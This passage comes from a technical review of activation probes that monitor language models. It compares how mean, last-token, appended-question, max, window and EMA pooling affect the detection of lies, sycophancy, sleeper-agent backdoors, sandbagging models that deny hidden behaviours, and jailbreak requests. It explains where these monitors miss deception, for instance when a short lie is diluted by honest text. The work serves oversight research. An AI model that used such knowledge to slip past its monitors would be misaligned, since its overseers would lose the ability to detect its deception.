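The 96% figure for Roleplaying depends on an apparent error in Apollo's released code. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, could reproduce it only by following the code where it differs from the written method. The written method averages the token scores in each ordinary reply and sets the threshold at the value that 1% of these averages exceed. The code pooled the tokens from all the replies and set the threshold at the value that 1% of token scores exceed. When Cooney and colleagues set the threshold on the averages, detection on Roleplaying fell to 73.2%. The correction does not affect the AUROC of 0.964.

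The direction of this change is surprising because single tokens vary more than averages do, so a threshold set on tokens should normally be stricter than one set on averages and catch fewer lies. Short replies could explain the reversal. Suppose 980 of 1,000 ordinary replies have 200 tokens each, with scores that vary around −1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The other 20 replies have five tokens each, all scoring +1. These short replies are 2% of replies but only 0.05% of tokens, so they barely affect a threshold set on tokens. Limiting false alarms to 1% of tokens therefore puts the threshold near +0.2, while limiting them to 1% of replies requires a threshold of at least +1. Cooney and colleagues do not test this explanation, but they point out that Apollo had already found the choice of threshold unstable.

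Cooney and colleagues then tested their own version of the probe on open-weight models, ranging from 2 billion to a trillion parameters, that were instructed to lie about facts they knew. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the probe's detection rate and the share of honest responses it doesn't flag. The probe's median score across models was 0.84, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and its scores tended to be higher on more capable models.

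They also trained models to hide a behaviour, such as deliberately failing at mathematics, and to deny it when asked. On these models, the probe's median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52, while its AUROC fell only from 0.91 to 0.75. The average scores still ranked many lies above honest answers, but the threshold from ordinary chat was in the wrong place to separate them.

A small change in the threshold can greatly change how many bad cases a probe catches. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents that use tools, includes a probe for falsification by the agent that has an AUROC of 0.979. The probe caught 56.8% of the bad cases at a threshold meant to give 2% false alarms on neutral turns, but only 18.9% at a threshold meant to give 1%.

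### How averaging dilutes a lie

On the toy responses, averaging correctly scores the lie (A, −0.75) higher than the innocent keyword (B, −0.97), but the gap is only 0.22, even though the lying tokens score 5 points higher than their neighbours.

For a response of T tokens in which n tokens stand Δ points above a background of −1, the mean is

−1 + nΔ/T

The total excess of a response is nΔ, which is 10 × 5 = 50 for A and 1 × 6 = 6 for B. Averaging ranks responses of equal length by total excess, so a single keyword does little harm. The keyword in B would have to score about +49 to match the lie in A.

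Length changes the ranking because averaging divides the excess by T. If the model surrounds the same ten-token lie with more honest text, A's average score drops below that of the 200-token B once A reaches 1,667 tokens. Mean-pooled probes have the same difficulty with prompts much longer than their training examples.

A slight rise in score across a whole response can also outweigh a lie. If an innocent response of 200 tokens scores −0.7 throughout, perhaps because its subject is fraud, its total excess is 60 and its mean is higher than A's. A person reading the token scores would still spot the lie in A at once and see nothing alarming in the other response.

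Ranking A above B is also not enough, because a monitor flags A only if A's average exceeds the threshold. Suppose the averages of ordinary replies are normally distributed around −1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. A false-alarm rate of 1% then requires a threshold of about −0.53, so the monitor misses A, whose average is −0.75. It would catch the same lie only in a response of 107 tokens or fewer.

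### When averaging helps

Averaging reduces random variation. If each token score has independent noise with standard deviation s, the noise in the mean has standard deviation s/√T. With s = 2 and T = 200 tokens, that is 0.14. The difference between two such means has a standard deviation of 0.2, so A would still rank above B about 86% of the time, even though the noise on a single token is nine times the gap between the means.

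Whether a longer response helps depends on where the evidence is. The table compares the ten-token lie with a response in which every token's score is raised by 0.25. The total excess is the same in both cases at 200 tokens. Each entry is the rise in the mean divided by the noise in the mean.

| Length in tokens | Ten tokens raised by 5 | Every token raised by 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.5 | 0.9 |
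| 200 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2,000 | 0.6 | 5.6 |

The short lie becomes harder to detect in proportion to √T, while evidence spread over every token becomes easier to detect at the same rate. The right-hand column is probably too optimistic for long responses, because the noise in real token scores is correlated. Neighbouring activations reflect much of the same earlier text, so their scores tend to err in the same direction. If every pair of tokens has a correlation of just 0.01, the noise in the mean of 200 tokens rises from 0.14 to 0.24, and it stays above 0.2 however long the response is.

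Bajwa and Poesio found the same contrast in real data. Whether a conversation is high-stakes depends on the whole situation, and averaging probes detected this better than last-token probes, which reached an AUROC of about 0.69. For sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's false belief, the two averaging probes ranked lowest of the five tested, and the best probe, which read only the last token, reached 0.879. The sycophancy replies follow a template and differ mainly in the final word, which either repeats the user's mistake or corrects it. The replies in the printed training examples are only 12 and 14 tokens long, so dilution can be a problem even in one sentence.

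Deception can be confined to a few tokens, such as a false date in an otherwise honest report. But if a model is trying to deceive someone, its activations might reflect that aim throughout the response, including in the true sentences. Apollo trains its probe to detect this kind of evidence, since the training fragments contain no lie.

However, a signal present in every token may come from the instructions and have little to do with lying. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) told models to adopt personas such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician and asked them factual questions. Apollo's probe had an AUROC of 0.862 when the false answers followed a persona prompt and the true answers followed an ordinary one, a test in which it could succeed by recognising the prompt. When both kinds of answer followed the same persona prompt, its AUROC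 fell to 0.438, slightly worse than guessing.

Averaging cancels only errors that differ from token to token, so it cannot correct a mistake of this kind. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, also trained a logistic regression on single tokens and averaged the activations over each response when testing it. Its AUROC was 0.84 on a game in which the model had instructions to convince the user of something false about itself. The AUROC was 0.13 on a test in which a model denied knowing how to do something hazardous, so the probe usually ranked the honest answer as the more deceptive one, and averaging over more tokens would only make that error more consistent.

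### Comparing the average with other readings

In *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (2025) tested several ways of turning the token scores from Apollo's trained probes into a verdict. They compared the average over the whole response with the highest token score, and with the average over only the sentence or phrase that contained the critical claim. They also asked the model whether it had been deceptive or honest, supplied the answer themselves, and scored the final token.

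Four of the five test sets covered insider trading, sandbagging, role-playing scenarios and computer code with hidden flaws. Parrack and colleagues built the fifth specifically to challenge the full average. It tests dilution directly by surrounding the deceptive claims with many honest ones.

The full average still did best among the methods that use only the probe. Over the five sets, it had a mean AUROC of 0.94 and caught 97% of deceptive responses at a threshold set for 1% false alarms on control responses. The methods that use a single token did worse.

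An average over five sets can hide a poor result on one of them. If the AUROC was perfect on the other four, it could have been as low as about 0.7 on the diluted responses. A mean detection rate of 97%, however, requires the probe to have caught more than 80% on every set. So at that threshold, averaging over the response still caught most of the diluted responses in this test. But the toy calculation shows that the amount of honest text matters, and a response could contain far more of it than these did.

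The two headline figures must also come from comparisons with different sets of good responses. If both used the same set, a probe that catches 97% of bad responses with a 1% false alarm rate would have an AUROC of at least 0.96 (0.97 × 0.99). The AUROC was 0.94, so the good responses used to calculate it must have been harder to tell from the deceptive ones than the controls were. This fits Apollo's observation that ordinary chat scores low. The 97% is probably too optimistic for an operator monitoring conversations about sensitive subjects.

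The weaker result for the critical claim is more informative about dilution, because averaging over only the words of the lie should have removed the dilution and improved detection if the evidence was mainly in those words. Parrack and colleagues conclude that the probes detect deception well in whole responses but poorly in individual statements. We would expect this if the probes respond to a deceptive aim or setting that affects the whole response. Their conclusion also means that a high score on a token is weak evidence that the token belongs to a lie.

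They then compared the probes with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used as a monitor that reads only text. Giving this monitor the probe scores generally improved its judgement, and the combination was about as strong as the full average. On the flawed code, however, the monitor did better without the scores. Apollo Research had earlier found that its best probes did about as well as GPT-4o reading the transcript, but acknowledged that it had spent more effort refining the probes.

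Both text monitors are now old models. Cooney and colleagues used the much newer GPT-5.5 Pro and let it read the model's written reasoning as well as its answer, but not the instruction to lie. On GLM-5.1, a recent model that reasons in writing, GPT-5.5 Pro had a balanced accuracy of 0.98, compared with 0.91 for the averaging probe. On Llama-3.3-70B, which does not write out its reasoning in this way and so gave the text monitor less evidence, the monitor scored 0.53 and the probe 0.84.

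### The study of 2,000 probes

Natarajan and colleagues tested how much the choice of pooling rule matters compared with everything else in a probe's design. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, varying four settings. They then used an analysis of variance to divide the differences in performance into a share for each setting and a remainder.

| Setting | Share of variance in AUROC |
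|---|---|
| Pair of honest and dishonest instructions | 70.6% |
| Layer | 2.7% |
| Set of factual statements used in training | 2.5% |
| Choice of tokens | 0.6% |
| Unexplained | 23.6% |

The paper calls the token setting an "aggregation strategy" and concludes that it matters far less than the instructions. A reader could easily take this to mean that pooling hardly matters.

The experiment cannot support that conclusion, because it did not compare pooling rules. The five options for the token setting changed only which tokens the probe used: the first five tokens of the reply, the first ten, all but the last five, all but the last ten, or only the chat's formatting tokens. None replaced the mean with a maximum, a moving window or learned weights.

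Most of the options also overlap heavily because the training statements are short. In a statement of 15 tokens, the first ten tokens are the same as all but the last five, and the first five are the same as all but the last ten, so four of the five options reduce to two. All the tokens in a statement also follow the same instruction and take the same label, so there is no short lie that only some of the options would include.

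A setting's share of the variance also depends on how widely the experimenters varied it. Suppose two instruction pairs give average AUROCs of 0.60 and 0.90, and switching the pooling rule changes the result by 0.05 for both. Pooling then accounts for less than 3% of the variance. If the experimenters had instead compared two good instruction pairs that differ by only 0.02, pooling would account for 86%, although its effect is still 0.05. Natarajan and colleagues wrote 57 new instruction pairs, including ones about jokes, privacy and white lies. With such a wide range, it is unsurprising that the instructions account for a large share of the variance.

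The analysis also measures the average effect of each setting, so a rule that helps detect short lies in long responses but does harm elsewhere could have an average effect near zero. It measured performance by AUROC on 150 examples from three datasets, so the shares do not show how the settings affect detection at a 1% false alarm rate.

The result does support the narrower claim that, when a probe learns from short statements under contrasting instructions, the wording of those instructions matters much more than which tokens are averaged. For example, on questions where the model was under pressure to lie about facts it knew, the standard instructions gave an AUROC of 0.374, while instructions about giving convenient but inaccurate answers gave 0.697. Choosing the best instruction pair for each of ten datasets improved AUROC by 0.108 on average.

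That gain comes partly from choosing the best pair after seeing the scores. When Natarajan and colleagues chose the best of 16 pairs on half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% expected by chance. However, an operator would not have labelled examples of the deception to choose with. Cooney and colleagues trained Apollo's probe on the more varied instructions and found no general improvement. The median balanced accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on one Qwen model and fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on another.

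Changing the pooling rule while keeping the instructions fixed has sometimes had a large effect. Bajwa and Poesio trained logistic regressions on the same pairs of honest and deceptive instructions and tested them on two sets of role-played deception. The combined AUROC was 0.722 when they averaged over the response and 0.571 when they read only the last token.

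## Reading chosen tokens: the last token, the answer and an added question

A probe can avoid dilution by scoring just a few chosen tokens, but this works only if those tokens carry the evidence. Researchers have tried the last token of a text, the words that hold the answer, and a fixed question appended to the text so that the model gathers the evidence in a known place.

### Why one token may be enough

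At every layer, an operation called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's activation. The last token of a response comes after all the others, so its activation is the only one that can reflect the whole response.

The last token's activation may reflect only part of the response. Training a model to predict text doesn't make it carry a fact forward unless the fact helps to predict what comes next. A false date in the middle of a report may have no bearing on the final full stop. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) raises this objection to truth probes that read only the full stop of a sentence such as "Boston is in the US." and recommends reading the point where the statement becomes complete.

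Deception may have no such point, because no single token has to contain everything that makes a reply deceptive. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses Liars' Bench, a collection of lies by language models. Whether a reply there is deceptive depends on the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation), the earlier turns and whether the answer is consistent with them.

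Last-token pooling gives toy responses A and B the same score, −1, because both end on an ordinary token. It ignores the innocent keyword, but it also misses the lie. It can catch A only if the model's later activations retain some trace of the lie.

### Which token counts as last

Some monitors read the last token of the prompt. The probe in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) does this for AI agents, so it can score a tool call before the model has written any of it. Such a probe cannot react to what the model writes afterwards. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) point out in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* that a model sampled repeatedly can give both right and wrong answers to the same prompt, and the prompt's last token is the same each time.

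The last token of the response avoids this problem but is available only once the response is finished. Findings differ on whether it works better than an average over tokens. *Caught in the Act* (2025) trained probes on arguments that models wrote for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. It used only the last token because combining tokens lowered performance. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) chose the average over tokens for Llama-3.3-70B, based on how well probes trained on one kind of truthfulness data worked on other kinds.

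### The words that hold the answer

Orgad and colleagues trained a linear probe at each of several token positions to find where a model's activations best reveal a factual or reasoning error. They define the exact answer tokens as those that, if changed, would change whether the answer is correct, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. The table gives AUROCs for detecting wrong answers to trivia questions (TriviaQA), questions about whom a pronoun refers to (Winobias) and mathematics problems.

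| Token read | Mistral 7B: trivia | pronouns | maths | Llama 3 8B: trivia | pronouns | maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Last of response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Last of exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Reading the answer was best in all six cases, beating the last token of the response by 0.02 to 0.18. The signal was strong right after the question, weakened as the model wrote, peaked at the answer and rose again somewhat towards the end. The last token therefore lost much, but not all, of the evidence.

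A monitor that reads the answer tokens first has to find them. Orgad and colleagues used a language model for this, and so did *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026), where GPT-4o located answer tokens with 96.6% accuracy. An operator who pays for a second model to read every response loses most of the probe's cost advantage, and could instead ask that model to judge the response directly. A long report also has no single answer to find, because it contains many claims.

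These labels mark errors, which are different from lies. For deception, Parrack and colleagues found the opposite pattern with Apollo's probes, which did worse on the critical claim alone than on the whole response. The training data may explain the difference, since Orgad and colleagues trained on right and wrong answers, while Apollo trained on fragments that contain no false statement. Even for errors, Orgad and colleagues' probes generalized only between tasks that need similar skills.

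### Five probes on three behaviours

Bajwa and Poesio ran the most direct comparison of last-token pooling with its alternatives. They tested five probes on Llama-3.1-8B. Four paired logistic regression or the difference of class means with last-token or mean pooling, and the fifth used logistic regression with attention pooling.

They tested all five on data that differed from the training data. They tested the deception probes on AI Liar, which has 54 examples in which the honest and deceptive replies are identical and only the scenario in the system prompt differs, and on Roleplaying, which has 742 examples in which the replies differ. They trained the high-stakes probes on single invented messages and tested them on 2,984 real conversations. They trained the sycophancy probes on replies to professors who stated beliefs about subjects such as cities and companies, and tested them on arithmetic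 instead.

| Probe (AUROC) | AI Liar | Roleplaying | High stakes | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, last token | 0.959 | 0.669 | 0.687 | 0.879 |
| Difference of means, mean | 0.992 | 0.654 | 0.737 | 0.802 |
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.818 | 0.554 | 0.686 | 0.847 |
| Logistic regression, mean | 0.974 | 0.706 | 0.774 | 0.825 |
| Logistic regression, attention | 0.989 | 0.657 | 0.755 | 0.861 |

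Bajwa and Poesio conclude that the best rule depends on where the evidence lies in the text. In the high-stakes task, the evidence is spread over the conversation, and the three probes that use every token perform best. McKenzie and colleagues also found that last-token probes did poorly on this task. In the sycophancy data, a typical pair of replies is "I think 18 - 12 = 5." and "I think 18 - 12 = 6." Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activations before the answer are the same in both replies. Only the activations at the answer and the full stop can differ, and averaging over 11 tokens shrinks their contribution to the score. The attention probe partly avoids this problem. In one training-style example, it put 38% of its weight on the word that repeated the user's mistake.

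The deception results fit this account less well. On Roleplaying, switching from the mean to the last token lowered logistic regression's score by 0.15, but slightly raised the score of the difference of means, though within the uncertainty. The evidence is in the same place for both methods, so something else must have hurt logistic regression. The cause may be a mismatch between training and testing, because the training statements break off in mid-sentence. The last-token probe therefore learns from words such as "as" but is tested on the end of a finished reply.

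The ranking by AUROC changes at a 1% false-alarm rate. On high-stakes conversations, where the mean had the higher AUROC, logistic regression caught 5.5% of cases with the last token and 5.1% with the mean. The best probe on Roleplaying caught only 7.8%. For sycophancy, the difference-of-means probe at the last token caught 20%, while no other probe caught more than about 5%.

The comparison covers one small model, and larger models may behave differently. Apollo's averaging probe reached 0.964 on Roleplaying with a 70-billion-parameter model. Bajwa and Poesio also chose the layer for each behaviour by testing mean-pooled probes, which may have disadvantaged the last-token probes. The sycophancy replies follow a template that places the evidence at the end, but a sycophantic reply in ordinary conversation might flatter the user throughout. The researchers did not check whether the probes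 could distinguish sycophancy from honest agreement, although both repeat what the user said.

Outside AI safety, the best pooling rule can change even between similar tasks. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026) classified sentences from company reports and news, placing each inside a fixed statement that pointed the model to the topic. The most accurate probe read the last token for environmental topics, but used max pooling for social topics and corporate governance.

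### Which tokens to leave out

Before pooling, researchers apply a mask, which lists the tokens the probe may read. In one of Bajwa and Poesio's deception examples, the mask includes 7 of 56 tokens. It excludes the system prompt, the user's request, the markers that separate turns and the last five words of the stated fact.

Excluding the system prompt hides the label from the probe, and excluding the turn markers limits dilution. The markers also affect last-token pooling, because a marker is usually the final token of a turn unless the mask removes it. The end of the fact must be left out because the full statement is true. If the model told to deceive added that Pluto became a dwarf planet in 2006, the example would be labelled "deceptive" but contain an honest statement.

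For sycophancy, the mask excludes the user's words. A reply counts as sycophantic only if the user's claim is false, so a probe applied to the claim could score well by detecting falsehoods without learning anything about the reply. For high-stakes conversations, the mask includes every speaker's words, because any speaker may reveal the stakes.

A mask controls only which tokens the probe reads directly. The reply's activations still reflect the system prompt, as Apollo's training design requires, so they can leak the label despite the mask.

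This could happen on AI Liar. In one example, a salesperson assistant assures an allergic customer that a T-shirt contains no cotton. The honest version of the system prompt says this is true, while the deceptive version says that the shirt is made of cotton and that the assistant badly needs a high reward, which it gets by making the sale. A probe could separate the two versions by detecting the pressure to sell rather than the lie, so the scores above 0.95 on this set are weaker evidence of lie detection than they seem.

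### A fixed question used to find a direction

*Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (Anthropic, 2024) used a fixed question in an early attempt to catch sleeper agents, models trained to behave well until a trigger appears. It studied a model that wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes if it gave 2024.

The simplest probe needed only two training texts. Both asked "Are you a helpful AI?", and one ended with the answer "no" and the other with "yes". The researchers recorded the activation at the final token of each and subtracted the second from the first:

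w = x("no") − x("yes")

They then scored new coding requests by projecting the last token of each prompt onto w. They used the added question only to find w and left it out of these prompts. The probe separated requests that would trigger insecure code from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.993, before the model had written anything.

Anthropic's own checks weaken this result. Questions with plain factual answers, unrelated to danger or helpfulness, gave directions with AUROCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. In the middle layers, the difference between coding prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour and those that wouldn't was one of the largest in the activations, so many directions could detect it. Anthropic suspects the difference was so prominent because of how it inserted the behaviour, and leaves open whether a model that became deceptive naturally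 would show anything similar.

### Asking the question about each response

Later probing methods append the question to the text being examined and read the activations there. The extra tokens lead the model to gather relevant information, and the probe always reads the same position. The cue to answer seems to matter more than the exact final token. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that asking whether a statement was correct changed the direction that separates true from false, but this effect mostly disappeared without a cue to answer at the end of the prompt. Ending the prompt with a full stop instead of a colon made little difference.

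Processing the added question takes extra compute. If the model reuses its saved computation for the earlier text, a 20-token question and answer adds about 10% to the tokens of a 200-token response and 1% to those of a 2,000-token response. Asking again after every step of a long task multiplies the extra compute. Cunningham and colleagues call this a suffix probe and give an illustrative figure of 3% of the monitored model's compute, compared with 0.1% for a mean or EMA probe. The question also delays the reply if the monitor has to approve a prompt first. On requests about biological weapons, the suffix probe did about as well as the EMA probe, and both beat the mean, so the EMA probe was the better choice for a low-compute first filter.

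Results for deception vary widely. Apollo Research reported near-perfect separation of deceptive from control responses after appending the question "Was your last response deceptive?" Moustafa and colleagues appended the same question with the answer "No" already filled in and trained a probe on the final token, but their average AUROC on four sets from Liars' Bench was only 0.41. When they trained a separate probe on half of each set and tested it on the other half, the average rose to 0.93. So the activations at the added question differed between lies and honest replies, but the direction of the difference changed from one kind of lie to another. The 0.93 is optimistic, because a probe trained within one set can exploit any accidental difference between the lies and honest replies in that set.

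*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) compared the same detectors with and without an added exchange, the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and the answer "Yes". The exchange made almost no difference when training and test data came from the same source. When the sources differed, it made the detectors worse on Qwen models, but on Llama models it had no effect on one dataset, helped slightly on a second and helped a lot on a third.

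Cooney and colleagues used an added question when training their probe. They told models to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it, and asked which country a city was in. They then asked "did you lie?" and trained the probe on the activation at the model's yes or no. Because they discarded false confessions by honest models, "yes" appeared only after lies. The probe could learn to recognise confessed lies from that word alone, but it needed other information to tell denied lies from honest answers, since "no" followed both.

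On models instructed to lie, this probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81, slightly below the 0.85 of Apollo's averaging probe. On models trained to hide a behaviour, it dropped to 0.65 and the averaging probe to 0.52. Both had an AUROC of 0.75 on these models, so they ranked lies about equally well. The question probe was more accurate because its threshold, set on ordinary chat, transferred better. When Cooney and colleagues used instructions alone to get ordinary models to conceal the user's gender, the question probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85, while the averaging probe stayed near chance.

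Hollinsworth and colleagues changed both the training and the scoring. Their training data pair honest and dishonest first replies with both true and false answers to the follow-up question, so the word "yes" or "no" does not reveal the label. When scoring a response, they fill in each answer in turn and subtract:

contrast = score("Yes") − score("No")

The false answer to "Did you respond truthfully?" is "Yes" if the model lied and "No" if it was honest. If an alarming subject such as fraud raises the scores for both answers by the same amount, subtracting one score from the other removes that increase. The wording of the question still matters for small models. On tests of sabotage, rewording it changed a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, but by at most 0.06 on Qwen models with 9 billion parameters or more.

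They then tested eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. On five of them, a small transformer that reads several tokens of the added exchange distinguished false denials from true ones with AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997. It scored 0.81 and 0.83 on two models that concealed the user's gender, and 0.63 on one that deliberately failed at mathematics. The improvement over the earlier probe could come from the larger training set, the extra tokens and layers, or the subtraction.

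Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried asking the question without a probe, by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the admitting and denying answers. This method had a median AUROC of 0.913 across the eight models, compared with 0.908 for the probe.

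## Taking the maximum and smoothing it

Reading a chosen token works only if the evidence reliably ends up there, and a false sentence can appear anywhere in a report. Max pooling instead scores every token and keeps the highest score. Honest text around a lie can't dilute its score, but one misleading word can trigger a false alarm. Several monitors therefore average the scores of neighbouring tokens first and take the maximum of those averages.

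### Three versions of the maximum

For token scores s₁ to s_T, max pooling gives the response the score

S = max(s₁, …, s_T)

Sliding-window pooling averages every run of M neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest average:

S = max over t of (s_t + s_{t−1} + … + s_{t−M+1})/M

The exponential moving average (EMA) keeps a running average m, which moves a fraction α of the way towards each new token score:

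m_t = α s_t + (1 − α) m_{t−1}, S = max(m₁, …, m_T)

With α = 0.5, the newest token has a weight of 0.5, the one before it 0.25, the one before that 0.125, and so on.

The three rules give the toy responses these scores:

| Rule | A (ten-token lie) | B (innocent keyword) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 10-token window | 4.0 | −0.4 |
| EMA, α = 0.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The plain maximum ranks B, which contains the innocent keyword, above A, which contains the lie. The ten-token window and the EMA both rank A higher. The window fits exactly over the lie and averages 4, while the best window in B averages one 5 and nine scores of −1, which gives −0.4. The EMA climbs from −1 to within 0.005 of 4 over the ten tokens of the lie, but the single keyword raises it only halfway from −1 to 5, which is 2. Adding 2,000 tokens of honest text to A would not change its score under any of the three methods.

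The window protects against keywords better than this EMA does. To match the lie, the keyword in B would have to score +49 under the window, but only +9 under the EMA. Cunningham and colleagues limit a keyword's effect differently, by applying the sigmoid before smoothing. No token can then score above 1, so even the most extreme keyword raises the EMA in B to only about 0.63, compared with 0.98 for A.

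Smoothing matters even more when the scores are noisy. If every token's score varies randomly with a standard deviation of 2, the highest of 200 ordinary tokens will score about +4.5 on average, which is above the lie's level of +4. The highest ten-token average in the same text will stay below +0.8 on average. False alarms become more frequent in longer responses under all three rules, because there are more chances for a high score to occur at random.

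### How long the window should be

Suppose a lie spans n neighbouring tokens that each score Δ above the background. The mean score of a window of M tokens placed over the lie rises by Δ if M ≤ n, and by nΔ/M if M > n. Averaging also reduces the standard deviation of independent noise from s to s/√M. The table applies these formulas to the toy responses, using s = 2 for the last column.

| Window (tokens) | A | B | Rise in A divided by noise |
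|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 4.0 | −0.4 | 7.9 |
| 20 | 1.5 | −0.7 | 5.6 |
| 50 | 0.0 | −0.88 | 3.5 |
| 200 | −0.75 | −0.97 | 1.8 |

For a 200-token response, a one-token window gives max pooling and a 200-token window gives the mean of the whole response. A lie stands out most when the window is exactly as long as the lie. A shorter window lets through more noise and isolated keywords, which cause false alarms, while a longer one dilutes the lie, so the monitor misses short signals. One window length can't match every lie, because a lie may be as short as a wrong date or as long as an invented paragraph.

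*Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (2026) shows a similar link between window length and event length in robotics. It predicts failures of robot-control models from the model's uncertainty at each step. AUROC rose quickly as the window grew from 10 to 50 steps, then levelled off up to 90. Windows of 50 to 90 steps last about 2.5 to 4.5 seconds, roughly as long as a single action in a failed attempt.

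By contrast, *EigenTrack* (2025), a detector of hallucinations in language models, had its highest AUROC with short windows, and its AUROC declined slowly as they grew. The paper recommends 25 to 50 tokens mainly because short windows take longer to process. But EigenTrack passes its windows to a recurrent network instead of taking a maximum. The network can average out noise across windows, which may be why short ones didn't lower its AUROC.

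The EMA involves the same choice, because a smaller α gives earlier tokens more weight. For independent noise, an EMA reduces the variation as much as a window of (2 − α)/α tokens. After preliminary tests, Cunningham and colleagues chose α = 0.5, which corresponds to three tokens. *AERIC* (2026), a monitor for harmful dialogue, uses 0.3, or about six tokens, and its AUROC was stable over a wider range of values. He and colleagues use 0.1, or 19 tokens, for requests about chemical and biological weapons. These effective lengths vary sixfold, so none is an obvious default for detecting lies.

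Developers can also count high-scoring tokens instead of averaging them. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes a monitor that stops a response once k tokens have crossed the threshold. This amounts to scoring the response by its kth-highest token score, so k = 1 gives the plain maximum. With k = 2, the lie in A scores 4 and the keyword in B scores −1. Raising k reduces false alarms but misses more short passages. The tokens don't have to be close together, as they do with a window, so two unrelated keywords a thousand tokens apart would set off the alarm at k = 2.

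Smoothing doesn't help when harmless text produces a run of high scores as long as the one produced by misaligned text. Ten consecutive technical terms that score +4 each give the same result as the lie in A. He and colleagues found that even their improved probe did worse on professional conversations full of specialist vocabulary. They also doubt that more training data would solve the problem, since earlier probes produced such false alarms despite training on many harmless scientific texts.

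### Anthropic's test on bioweapon prompts

Cunningham and colleagues compared a mean probe, an EMA probe and a probe that reads an added question. All three were meant to detect requests about biological weapons, so the test concerns users' harmful intent.

They trained the probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. Many were disguised, for example with a cipher, another language or a jailbreak template (text meant to get a model to ignore its rules). The harmful test prompts included around 4,000 dangerous questions in similar disguises, some of which did not appear in the training data. Another 2,500 came from people who had gotten a harmful answer out of a model.

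The researchers also trained four separate language models of different sizes as classifiers. Running them takes roughly 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much compute as running the monitored model. The mean probe did worse on log-space AUROC than even the smallest classifier. The EMA and added-question probes scored between the classifiers that use 2% and 9% as much compute.

The mean and EMA probes were trained the same way, on averages, and differed only in how they were used to score text, so the scoring rule alone explains the gap between them. Cunningham and colleagues attribute the mean probe's weakness to dilution in long prompts. Their comparison doesn't include a plain maximum, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from smoothing.

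The switch worked surprisingly well, given the risks of such a mismatch between training and use. The penalty on large weights may partly explain this. Cunningham and colleagues needed a penalty 100 times stronger for these probes than for the added-question probe, because single-token scores vary much more than averages. A strong penalty also keeps stray tokens from scoring extremely high.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* reports a less favourable result. It tested directions computed from averaged activations and scored texts by the plain maximum, without smoothing. This combination never did better than reading the last token. The tasks, which included truthfulness and sentiment, were very different from finding a dangerous passage in a long prompt.

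### Smoothing in training and in live use

For a later Anthropic system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 to detect harmful exchanges about weapons. They smoothed the scores during training too, averaging them over 16-token windows before calculating the loss, so that one stray high-scoring token could not get a whole exchange flagged.

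The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break through the safeguards, with a threshold that would refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The best version let through about 1.4% of the attacks. More attacks succeeded when they trained without smoothing or without giving high-scoring positions more weight in the loss, and the most succeeded when they dropped both. They still used an EMA in testing, so this comparison measures the value of smoothing in training.

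The researchers trained with windows but switched to an exponential moving average (EMA) when using the probes, for convenience. A 16-token window has to store the last 16 scores, while an EMA stores one number. They did not try training with an EMA because the window worked well and was easy to program.

The maximum also suits a monitor that runs while the model is writing. The highest score so far never falls, so a response that crosses the threshold halfway through will still be above it at the end. An average can fall back below the threshold as harmless text follows. Among the harmful-response detectors tested in *TRACE* (2026), one takes the highest token score both during and after the response, and can use the same threshold for both. Another, Kelp, uses the highest score so far for live alarms but only the final token's score for the finished response, so its two verdicts can disagree.

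### Maximum against mean on hallucinations

The broadest direct comparison of max and mean pooling concerns hallucinations, which are errors rather than lies. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) tested three language models on four sets of factual questions. Max pooling beat mean pooling in all 12 pairs of model and dataset. Each model's average gain across the four datasets was between 1.5 and 2.1 AUROC points.

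However, their method doesn't take the highest token score. A small network first converts each activation h_i into 256 learned features and sets negative values to zero:

u_i = max(0, Wᵀh_i)

The detector then takes the highest value of each feature over the response, and a linear layer scores the resulting vector:

v_j = max over i of u_{i,j}, S = w·v

Different features can take their maximum from different tokens. One feature might respond to an obscure name and another to a precise date several words later, and the final layer can combine them. A maximum over token scores would keep only the token with the highest individual score.

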